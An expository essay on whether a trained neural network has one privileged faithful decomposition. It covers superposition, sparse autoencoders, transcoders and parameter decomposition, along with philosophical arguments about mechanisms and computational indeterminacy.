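# Arguments that a neural network's own computation fixes one privileged decomposition

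## Trained networks, their decompositions and the claim that one is privileged

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic units. Its adjustable numbers start out more or less random, and a training procedure tunes them until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure, but they do not choose, and mostly do not know, how the trained network gets its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out, usually by first breaking the network into parts simple enough to study one at a time. A decomposition is a division of the network into parts that together account for what it does.

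Researchers have several ways to decompose a network, and the results differ. Monism is the view that the network carries out one computation by one mechanism, so at most one of these decompositions can describe it faithfully. Few authors argue for monism outright, though many write as if it were true.

### A network with three neurons

Suppose a trained network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two middle neurons, A and B, and one output neuron. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds the results. A computes x₁ − x₂ (weights 1 and −1), and B computes x₂ − x₁ (weights −1 and 1). A and B then each apply a nonlinearity to their sum, in this case the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output neuron adds the two results (weights 1 and 1).

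When the inputs are 3 and 1, A's sum is 2 and B's sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 2. When the inputs are 1 and 4, A gives 0 and B gives 3, so the output is 3. The network computes the distance between its two inputs. The values that A and B pass on are their activations, which change with the input, while the six weights are fixed after training. A and B together form a layer.

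Without the ReLU, the output would be (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁), which is zero for every input. More generally, layers without nonlinearities between them are equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by one weight matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

The activations of A and B are a pair of numbers, so they mark a point in a plane. Likewise, the activations of a layer with d neurons mark a point in a d-dimensional activation space. The six weights, written in a row as (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1), mark a point in a six-dimensional weight space. Both spaces are far larger for language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) study a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which they call small. Most language models are transformers, in which blocks of neurons alternate with attention heads,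 units that carry information from one word to another. Every block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later blocks take as input.

Nobody would dispute how to divide the three-neuron network into parts. A is active when x₁ is larger, B is active when x₂ is larger, and the two are never active together.

### Why single neurons often fail as parts

In interpretability research, a feature is a property that a network encodes in its activations. A vision model might have a feature for curves. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the ideal case as one feature to one neuron, but trained networks often depart from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such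 a neuron is called polysemantic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set a stricter test, requiring that the neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that tampering with it change the behaviour associated with each. Under either description, an observer learns rather little from knowing that the neuron is active.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. If there are more features than neurons, then some neuron has to serve several of them, a point that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes by the pigeonhole principle. The same work uses three colours in two dimensions as a small case, and the arithmetic for three features and two neurons is easy to follow. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

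- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature off the activations by measuring how far they extend along its direction. When only red is present, the reading for red is 1 and the readings for green and blue are −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative readings, so two neurons can carry three features without loss when only one is present at a time. When red and green are both present, their readings each drop to 0.5, because the two directions partly cancel. The scheme therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, and degrades as more coincide.

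Small networks can learn superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits Elhage and colleagues with showing this explicitly in trained networks. With five features and two neurons, the five feature directions can form a regular pentagon. The evidence for large language models is less direct, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis.

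Neurons can be polysemantic even in a layer that has no more features than neurons, so polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons encodes two features. One feature raises both neurons equally, along (1, 1), and the other raises one neuron and lowers the other, along (1, −1). The two directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that rotating a set of perpendicular directions can produce polysemantic neurons without crowding. A neuron may therefore be the wrong unit either because the layer has too many features or because the features lie at an angle to the neurons.

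### What researchers divide instead

If neurons will not do, there are three other things to cut up: the activations, the graph of computational steps, and the weights.

The best-known method for activations is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. If h is the activation vector, D the list of directions and z the amounts of each, then training looks for D and z that make

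‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises large amounts, so most entries of z end up at zero. The researcher picks λ, the price of using more, and also the length of the list, which in the settings that Barez and colleagues tabulate runs from two to sixteen times the dimension of the activations.

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal state but not the step that produced it. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates the step. It takes a layer's input, activates a few of its own parts, and adds up their contributions to approximate the layer's output. The approximation can be rough. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neuron blocks of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, a variant whose parts can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The resulting model's most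 likely next token matched the original's on roughly half of the prompts.

In the graph of computational steps, the nodes are units such as attention heads and neuron blocks, and the edges are the signals between them. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as identifying the person a sentence's indirect object refers to. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), a method by Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from an altered input, and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold.

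The most recent methods decompose the network's weights. Parameter decomposition writes the whole weight vector as a sum of vectors, and looks for a sum in which few of the vectors matter on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this kind in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* because they were unhappy with the obvious alternative, a neuron-by-neuron account. They grant that such an account is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and "fails to carve the network at its joints", which assumes that the network has natural divisions.

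### Exact division is not unique

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders approximate, so one might blame their disagreements on error and expect them to fade as the methods improve. But exact divisions can disagree too. The simplest case is the 2×2 identity matrix, the table of weights that passes two numbers through unchanged. Here are two ways to write it as a sum:

```
[1  0]   [1  0]   [0  0]
[0  1] = [0  0] + [0  1]

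[1  0]   [½  ½]   [ ½  −½]
[0  1] = [½  ½] + [−½   ½]
```

The identity map on the plane is the sum of the projections onto the horizontal and vertical axes. It is also the sum of the projections onto the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. For the input (3, 1), the first two projections give (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the rotated ones give (2, 2) and (1, −1). Both pairs add up to exactly (3, 1).

Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees. The number of parts isn't fixed either. If we project onto the red, green and blue directions from the colour example and take two-thirds of each projection, the three pieces also sum to the identity.

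Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) encountered this case in practice in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They placed an identity matrix in the middle of the toy network that compresses five features into two neurons, and allowed their method twenty pieces. It used two pieces for the identity, which summed to that matrix as required, and shrank the rest to almost zero. In a larger toy network, they found that the method split one matrix into fifty pieces. They note that these pieces need not align with any particular set of axes, and that this does no harm because all fifty are active together.

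Given that remark, the monist could reply that perhaps the identity matrix is one part and should not have been split. But this reply adds a condition, that pieces which always work together belong together, to the requirement that the parts add up to the right total. That requirement alone does not determine which decomposition to choose.

The rest of the network may also supply a condition. Suppose the identity matrix feeds two ReLU neurons, and the pieces of (3, 1) pass through them separately. The axis pieces (3, 0) and (0, 1) come out unchanged and add up to (3, 1), the correct answer. The rotated pieces (2, 2) and (1, −1) become (2, 2) and (1, 0), which add up to (3, 2). Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, dividing the input along the neuron axes preserves the sum, while a rotated division can change it. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. Barez and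 colleagues explain that the residual stream has none because no operation there singles out the neuron axes.

Here the network's own computation favours one division over another, as a monist hopes, but this does not establish the monist's claim. Researchers also find polysemantic neurons in layers with a privileged basis, so the axes that the nonlinearity favours can still be poor guides to what the layer encodes.

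### What monism claims

Monism is the view that a given trained network has at most one faithful decomposition, apart from trivial relabelling. A decomposition is faithful if it correctly describes how the network computes its outputs, which is a stronger requirement than matching the outputs or summing to the weights.

Monism claims that a network has at most one faithful decomposition, so it would still hold if a network had none. To get "exactly one", a monist must separately argue that a faithful decomposition exists. In their 2026 work on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all their conditions strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Two faithful decompositions of the same network that differ in more than labelling would refute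 monism, but a long failure to find even one would not.

Some decompositions differ only in labelling. Reordering or renaming the parts changes nothing, and neither does rescaling a direction if its coefficient is adjusted to match. A sparse autoencoder can record a contribution of (3, 0) as three units of the direction (1, 0) or as one and a half units of (2, 0). Statisticians ignore the same differences when they call a model identifiable "up to" permutation and rescaling. Rotation does change the decomposition, since the two splits of the identity matrix contain different parts, which do different things to the same input.

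If there is a fact about which decomposition is faithful, two methods that divide a network into different parts cannot both be right, and better evidence could decide between them. If there is no such fact, a safety team's report that it found no mechanism for deception applies only to the decomposition it used, and an equally good decomposition might have revealed such a mechanism.

Barez and colleagues list whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description among the field's unsolved problems, and advise users of sparse autoencoders to present their features as one valid approximate decomposition. They also note that one can explain the same circuit by how attention heads route information or by the simple matrices inside them, and that the choice of level depends on what the researcher cares about. The definition of monism does not specify a level. Merging two parts of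 a faithful decomposition into one coarser part changes more than the labels, yet it hardly seems to make the description false. A monist therefore has to say how fine the parts should be, and justify the answer by facts about the network rather than the researcher's interests.

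## The general argument for a single faithful decomposition

Monism starts from the thought that a network gets its answers in some particular way, so that a description of how it does so is either right or wrong. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. On each input, the network runs one definite process.
2. That process is one mechanism.
3. A faithful decomposition reports that mechanism.
4. Incompatible decompositions cannot both report it.

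Therefore at most one decomposition is faithful.

The wording is a reconstruction, because researchers who rely on the conclusion rarely argue for it.

### Who takes the conclusion for granted

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) list circuit papers that seem to assume a behaviour has a single explanation. They know of no circuit paper that states this assumption, but the wording often implies it. Wang and colleagues write of "discovering the circuit" that identifies indirect objects, Cammarata and colleagues write of "the curve circuit", and Conmy and colleagues report that their method "fully recovers the circuit" of a toy model.

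The word "the" is weak evidence that a writer assumes there is only one decomposition, since people say "the way to the station" without denying that there are other ways. "Recovers" is stronger evidence, because one can only recover what was already there. Méloux and colleagues also offer a psychological explanation for the assumption, which is that people prefer one coherent account and dislike leaving a question open. If so, the assumption would feel obvious whether or not it was true.

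Braun and colleagues, who introduced parameter decomposition, come closer to stating the general argument. They object that a neuron-by-neuron account fails to divide the network into its natural parts because it does not reflect the network's "deeper underlying mechanistic structure". They also argue that if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one mechanism, perhaps spread over many neurons and several layers, then a single vector in weight space implements this knowledge. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and deleting the vector should have no effect on any other input's output.

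They also hedge, describing in their introduction the difficulty of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues make the same reservation about networks larger than toy models. They also deny having strong presuppositions about what a mechanism is, but they assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could divide it into separate working units. These hedges concern whether mechanisms exist, which a monist can also doubt, because monists claim only that there is at most one privileged set of mechanisms. The hedges do not address whether there might be several equally good sets, which is the possibility that would trouble a monist.

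### Three senses of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" in at least three senses:

- **Behavioural faithfulness:** the parts reproduce the network's outputs.
- **Parameter faithfulness:** the parts add up to the network's actual weights.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the parts reproduce how the network gets its outputs, as shown by what happens when someone changes or removes a part.

Behavioural faithfulness is always relative to a set of inputs. The forum post *How far can observation take us* calls it "observational faithfulness" and defines it over a domain D, where the explanation and the network must give the same output for every input in D.

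Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a decomposition can reproduce outputs by the wrong route. He asks readers to treat the note as preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, but the example is simple enough to check by hand. The network to explain takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

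Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network while keeping few of its own parts active. On ordinary data, in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, the transcoder learned almost exactly the two pieces in the formula. He then made one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now developed an extra part, which detects p and outputs p:

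p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, then when the input is p, the product p·x is 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the part outputs p, which is the correct answer. When only the first number is 1 and the rest are zero, p·x is 1, the ReLU gives 0, and the part outputs zero. The extra part appears because the training penalises active parts. A correct account of p needs three active parts, one for each non-zero number, while the memorised answer needs only one. Olah found that the effect depended on how often the point recurs multiplied by how heavily the training rewards sparsity.

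The original network does not treat p specially, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network did not. A small change to the input shows this. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). The memorised part, with the values above, returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), which lowers two outputs whose inputs did not change. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty for mismatches between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, and the memorised part disappeared, although some of the remaining parts stayed slightly misaligned. He does not present this as a general remedy, and he expects that a perfect match would be the wrong target in networks with superposition.

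Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder has limited room to misrepresent the network's computation, because it replaces one step at a time and has to match the network's state after each. Cross-layer transcoders have more room, since their parts can contribute directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy network that computes Boolean functions, where the correct circuit is known. The transcoders can replace a deep circuit, in which each step depends on the one before, with a sum of shallow one-step circuits that produces the same behaviour.

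One might hope to catch every such error by testing more inputs, as the change from 1 to 0.9 did here. But two different routes can agree on every possible input. Recall the three-neuron network, which computes the distance between x₁ and x₂ as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Here is another way to get the same number with only one ReLU:

2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)

The second formula gives 4 − 2 = 2 for inputs 3 and 1, and 0 + 3 = 3 for inputs 1 and 4, the same results as before. The two formulas agree on every input, but their results differ when a piece is removed. Without neuron B, the original network still returns 2 for inputs 3 and 1 but returns 0 for 1 and 4. Removing one of the second formula's two pieces gives 4 and 0, and removing the other gives −2 and 3. In a forum discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a participant makes the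 same point about multiplication, which different circuits could perform perfectly in different ways.

Parameter faithfulness is stricter than behavioural faithfulness. Braun and colleagues note that parts which sum to the network's weights must reproduce its behaviour when all are present, but parts that reproduce the behaviour need not sum to the weights. Parameter faithfulness still does not guarantee the right mechanism. Both ways of splitting the identity matrix satisfy it, although only the axis pieces still add up correctly after a ReLU. The few components active on an input might also produce the right output by a different computation, so in some experiments Braun and colleagues also train the intermediate activations to match the original network's.

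The argument for monism works only if "faithful" means mechanistically faithful throughout. Premise 3 says that a faithful decomposition describes the network's mechanism. This is false if "faithful" means behaviourally faithful, because the one-ReLU formula gives all the right outputs but describes the wrong mechanism. It is also false if "faithful" means parameter-faithful, because the pieces can add up correctly without showing which of them work separately.

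The likely mistake is to change the meaning of "faithful" partway through the argument. A researcher checks that a decomposition reproduces the network's outputs, calls it faithful for that reason, and concludes that a rival decomposition must be wrong. But the check establishes only behavioural faithfulness, which any number of rival decompositions can share.

### One mechanism for what?

Premise 1 is the least controversial. A network's weights and input fix every activation, so anyone who runs the same arithmetic gets the same numbers at every step. Some philosophers doubt that even a complete record of a physical system's states settles which computation it performs, but they accept that the states are definite.

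The process varies with the input. Neuron A supplies the output when the inputs are 3 and 1, and neuron B supplies it when they are 1 and 4. A decomposition has to cover both cases, so the monist needs to group many processes into one mechanism. This requirement makes premise 2 more than a restatement of premise 1.

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) finds that philosophers' leading definitions of a mechanism differ more in language than in content. All of them describe a physical system with organised parts whose interactions bring about or constitute some phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) says that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, a principle sometimes called Glennan's Law after the philosopher Stuart Glennan. This is awkward for a monist, because whether something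 belongs to a mechanism depends on whether it is relevant to that phenomenon. A valve in an engine belongs to one mechanism if we want to explain how the engine runs and to another if we want to explain the noise.

The philosopher Carl Craver draws a stronger conclusion in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), where he argues against a theory of natural kinds, the groupings that science is supposed to discover rather than invent. On that theory, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together, so mechanisms would supply objective boundaries between kinds. Craver replies that they cannot, because human convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

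The last of these decisions is the one that bears on neural networks. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a discussion of the paper, quotes Craver as holding that a mechanism's boundaries depend on a prior judgement of relevance to the phenomena "we seek to predict, explain, and control".

Even the three-neuron network shows the effect. If the phenomenon is that the network outputs the distance between its inputs, both middle neurons and all six weights belong to the mechanism. If it is that the output increases as x₁ rises further above x₂, only neuron A and its weights matter. If it is that the output is never negative, the four first-layer weights don't matter, because the ReLUs and the positive output weights guarantee that result whatever the first layer does.

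On the view that the encyclopedia describes as the default among these philosophers, our interests pick the phenomenon, but the causal facts still settle what is relevant to it. The monist can naturally reply by fixing the phenomenon once and for all as the network's whole behaviour, meaning its complete mapping from inputs to outputs. That choice is obvious for a network in a way that no choice is for a kidney, since a physiologist may care about blood pressure or about the balance of salt and water.

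The reply is good, but it leaves open which inputs to consider. Braun and colleagues look for the fewest components that replicate the network's behaviour on its training distribution, the kind of data it learned from. If the three-neuron network had been trained only on cases where x₁ was larger, neuron B would never have been active, so the mechanism for the network's behaviour on that data would leave it out, while the mechanism for its behaviour on all possible inputs would include it. A monist can settle the matter by choosing all inputs, but most possible inputs to a language model are strings that nobody would write, and the network's handling of them would then count as much as its handling of English.

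A more serious difficulty is that the reply settles what belongs to the mechanism but not how the mechanism divides into parts. Once the phenomenon is everything the network does, nearly the whole network belongs to the mechanism, and we can accept that there is only one mechanism. But monism is a claim about how to divide it. According to the encyclopedia, dividing a mechanism into parts is a further problem, and people's choices are guided partly by what makes the workings clear to them or gives them simple generalisations.

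The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed that a system's components are groups of elements that interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside the group. Algorithms can search for such groups, so the division would not depend on taste. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Craver's 2007 objection that interaction strength alone cannot determine the parts, because which interactions are relevant depends on what one takes the mechanism to be doing. The monist has already answered this objection by fixing the phenomenon. That still leaves a problem, because strength comes in degrees. A system may have tight groups inside looser ones, as Simon expected, and it could then be divided at more than one level.

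It's also unclear how far Simon's expectation applies to trained networks. He supported it with a parable of two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds stable subassemblies and loses little work at each interruption, while the other has to start again from nothing. By analogy, evolution should favour systems in which damage stays local. Networks, however, are usually trained by adjusting all their weights together, a little at a time, and interrupting training doesn't undo earlier progress. Trained networks may have separable parts for other reasons, but a monist would need further argument to apply Simon's reasoning to them.

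### Coarse and fine descriptions

The last premise is that incompatible decompositions cannot both be correct descriptions of the mechanism. This is a matter of logic if "incompatible" means contradictory, but decompositions can differ without contradicting each other.

The three-neuron network can be correctly described as a single part that computes the distance between the inputs, as two parts that each handle one direction of difference, or as a list of every multiplication, addition and ReLU. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a precedent in the work of David Marr, who studied vision and emphasised that the same mechanism can be described by the mathematical function it computes, the algorithm it follows, or the hardware that carries the algorithm out.

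Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, yet give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Philosophers who accept several explanations of one thing usually have in mind explanations with different goals or levels of detail, which are compatible under this definition.

That definition makes the last premise hard to deny but weakens the conclusion, because the premises now show only that no two *incompatible* decompositions are both faithful. Monism needs the same result for any two that differ in more than labels, and the coarse and fine accounts of the three-neuron network differ in that way without being incompatible. To rule one of them out, the monist has to pick a level of detail. Craver's remarks on types of mechanism suggest that it would be hard to do this from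 the facts alone. He argues that a description that is too abstract hides real differences, while one that is too detailed makes every individual mechanism a type of its own. He thinks that where to stop in between depends on what we want to do with the description.

A monist could make the weaker claim that there is one faithful *family* of decompositions, in which every coarse member comes from merging parts of a finer one. This claim would still be substantial, because it would rule out two decompositions that cut across each other, such as the axis pieces and the rotated pieces of the identity matrix.

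Even those two do not contradict each other as they stand, because "5 = 2 + 3" and "5 = 1 + 4" are both correct sums. They conflict only if someone adds that the parts are the units in which the network actually works, so that, for example, they could pass through the next ReLU separately without changing the total. The last premise therefore needs decompositions that include claims about what would happen if someone separated, changed or removed the parts, not just lists of parts.

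Olah allows for another kind of harmless difference. He separates whether a transcoder captures the true mechanisms from whether it captures them in the simplest way, and he can imagine the same mechanism having several explanations. For instance, a network might represent a quantity along a continuous curve, which a transcoder might approximate with many separate features. He sees this more as an added burden on understanding than as an error. Someone who agrees can believe in one true mechanism and still expect more than one acceptable decomposition of it.

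### An accurate description that monists reject

The neuron-by-neuron description, whose accuracy Braun and colleagues concede, puts all of this to work. For the three-neuron network one can check it against all three senses of "faithful". Write the six weights in a row as before and give each middle neuron the weights on its own connections:

```
A:       (1, −1,  0,  0,  1,  0)
B:       (0,  0, −1,  1,  0,  1)
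A + B:   (1, −1, −1,  1,  1,  1)
```

The two parts add up to the actual weights, so the description is parameter-faithful, and with both parts present it gives the right outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues propose testing mechanistic faithfulness by checking whether, on any input, every set of parts that includes the important ones is enough to produce the output. For the inputs 3 and 1, only A is important. Removing B leaves the output at 2. Halving B's weights changes its sum from −2 to −1, which the ReLU still turns into zero. The same holds in any larger network built like this one, since shrinking the weights of an inactive neuron leaves it inactive.

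This result is welcome in the small network, because anyone would choose A and B as its parts, but it is a problem in a large one. If the neuron-by-neuron description is faithful, and at most one decomposition is, then every decomposition that cuts across neurons is unfaithful, including any that uses the vector for the blue sky, which may span many neurons in several layers.

Braun and colleagues avoid this result by requiring more than accuracy. They object to the neuron-by-neuron description because it is long and because its parts are polysemantic. The objection to polysemantic parts depends on already having a view of what counts as one concept, since a neuron that responds to both city names and dates still does a single thing in terms of its weights. The objection to length leads to their other two requirements, that as few components as possible are active on each input and that each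 component is as simple as possible.

Other monists may prefer a different criterion, but they all need one besides accuracy, because the neuron-by-neuron description is also accurate. They also have to show that their criterion picks out a fact about the network. Brevity makes a description easier for people to read, but the four premises don't imply that a network's mechanism has a short description.

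## Whether a physical system computes only one thing

The general argument for monism assumes that a network runs one definite process on each input. Philosophers have long disputed whether a definite process is also a definite computation. A rock, for example, passes through a definite series of physical states. If someone can match those states to the steps of any program they like, the states alone don't determine which program the rock is running.

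The dispute began as one about minds. According to computational functionalism, anything that runs the right computation has a mind, so if rocks run every computation, rocks have minds. But the argument that rocks run every computation would also undermine any claim that a system's workings determine what it computes, including a monist's claim about a neural network.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

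Hilary Putnam gave the most detailed version of the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His theorem, as quoted in Giunti's *What is a physical realization* (2017), is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which.

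Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof, which uses an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. He assumes that its complete physical state never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Let s₁ stand for all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second minute, and so on. Putnam then sorts these into two groups, a and b:

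```
minute:      1    2    3    4    5    6    7
rock:        s₁   s₂   s₃   s₄   s₅   s₆   s₇
group:       a    b    a    b    a    b    a
automaton:   A    B    A    B    A    B    A
```

The rock is in group a whenever the automaton is in state A, and in group b whenever the automaton is in state B, so Putnam concludes that the rock implements the automaton. The same argument works for any other automaton, because the rock's states never repeat and one can therefore sort them into whatever groups the automaton requires.

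Searle (1990) similarly claims in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind his back is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He considers it a deeper problem that being a 0 or a 1, unlike mass, is not a physical feature of an object, since somebody has to treat a physical state as a symbol. Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall, but he thinks every computation would still be relative to an observer.

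### What the rock lacks

Chalmers accepts that the rock passes through the series of states but denies that this is enough to implement the automaton. An automaton's rule covers what would follow each state, however the machine got there. If the weather had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. An automaton may also have further states, C and D, that don't occur between 12:00 and 12:07, and Putnam's construction doesn't match them to anything in the rock. Putnam has matched the rock to a trace, the list of states from a single run, and many different automata can produce the same trace.

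A researcher who only records a network's activations faces the problem Putnam raised, because the recording shows only the states that occurred. To test whether the network follows a rule, the researcher has to change an activation and see what happens.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers by defending a weaker claim, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This may be a problem for theories of mind, since it would be odd if a person's experience depended on machinery that stays idle throughout. It is less of a problem for monists, because whether a decomposition is faithful to a network's mechanism depends on more than a single run.

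Chalmers also shows that Putnam's construction is easy to repair. The repaired version uses a system with a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it is given. Each dial setting gives a separate sequence of states, so setting 1 can stand for the run that starts in A and setting 2 for a run that starts in C. Any system with a clock and a dial then implements every automaton that takes no input, and marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to matter, because each state can lead to only one next state.

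Automata with inputs are harder to match, because the system must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never received. But if the system keeps a record of all its inputs, every history of inputs leaves it in a different state, and one can again sort the states at will. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs zero and another that works out whether its input is prime, then outputs zero regardless of the answer. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second.

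Chalmers's solution is to treat each state as a list of components instead of a single item. In this model, which he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each component changes according to its own rule. A physical system implements one only if it has a separate region for each component and every combination of component values leads to the correct next state. Sorting whole states into convenient groups no longer works, because a grouping that fits one combination will fail on others.

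The sorting trick still works if every component records the full state of all the others. But with three components, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer, and the system would be too large to fit in the known universe. Chalmers would like to exclude even these imaginary systems, perhaps by requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move variables around in memory.

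Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, disagrees with Chalmers about what computation is, but agrees that Chalmers's account of implementation largely avoids the results of Putnam and Searle. Chalmers grants that one system usually implements several automata. He expects a brain to implement many, depending on the part and the level of detail, and he accepts that our purposes may decide which one we mention. On his account, each description is still objectively true or false. This is a good answer to the claim that everything computes everything, but monists need more, because they say that only one description is the right one.

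### One gate, AND or OR

A narrower argument survives Chalmers's reply. It uses devices that are built to compute, and it respects every condition that he imposes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, in which every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. To say which logical function the gate computes, we have to decide which voltage means "true" (T) and which means "false" (F):

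| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low | high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high | low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

A logic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means true. If low means true, the same gate computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is. Under both labellings, the gate behaves reliably and responds correctly to every input, and neither labelling requires grouping its states in strange ways. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is no fact about which of the two functions it computes.

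They think the list of physical inputs and outputs, which they call the grounding function, is a scientific hypothesis about the device and has to fit the evidence. The indeterminacy comes from the labels.

Some logical functions stay the same when the labels "true" and "false" are swapped. NOT, for example, turns true into false and false into true, so swapping the labels gives NOT again. Logicians call such functions self-dual. Their share shrinks as the number of inputs grows, from 4 of the 16 functions of two inputs to one in 65,536 functions of five inputs. These figures count all functions equally, but training does not pick functions at random, so the share may differ among the functions that neural networks learn. Still, the figures show that a larger device is not necessarily less ambiguous.

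Shagrir describes a gate with a different ambiguity. Its voltages can be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If low and medium both count as 0 and high counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If low counts as 0 and medium and high both count as 1, it computes OR. High means 1 and low means 0 in both accounts, which differ only over whether to group medium with low or with high. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have confused this problem of grouping voltages with the problem of labeling them, and should treat the two separately.

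How the levels are grouped can change what a larger machine seems to be doing. Shagrir pairs the three-level gate with a second gate whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. When both inputs are high, the first gate's output is high and the second's is medium. If medium counts as 0, the outputs are 10, binary for two, and the machine is adding 1 and 1. If medium counts as 1, the outputs are 11, and the machine is two OR gates side by side.

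### What might settle the answer

Shagrir uses these cases to argue for a semantic view of computation, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. He argues that a system can implement several automata at once, yet in a given context we count only one of them as its computation. The system's internal physical properties can't determine which one, because the same properties implement all the candidates. He proposes that the content of the system's states does. Suppose the three-level gate sits in a sensor. If low and medium outputs both represent apples, and high outputs represent oranges, the sensor computes AND. If medium outputs represent oranges instead, it computes OR.

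He allows that some changes of content don't affect which function the system computes. If low and medium came to represent green, and high came to represent red, the sensor would still compute AND, because the grouping would be the same.

Other philosophers want an answer that does not mention representation. Joe Dewhurst identifies the computation with the table of voltages, which leaves nothing to interpret. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate would then compute a different function from a hydraulic one, or from an electrical one that runs at different voltages. Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this by keeping the pattern of three levels and ignoring what they are made of. Shagrir replies that two sensors would still compute different things if one distinguished an extra level that played no part in its task. By that standard, hardly any two systems would perform the same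 computation.

Gualtiero Piccinini looks instead at what the device is connected to. On his view, if the output drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, the device computes AND. Shagrir answers with a case in which medium outputs move the arm a little. We then have to decide whether a small movement counts as movement, which is the original problem again.

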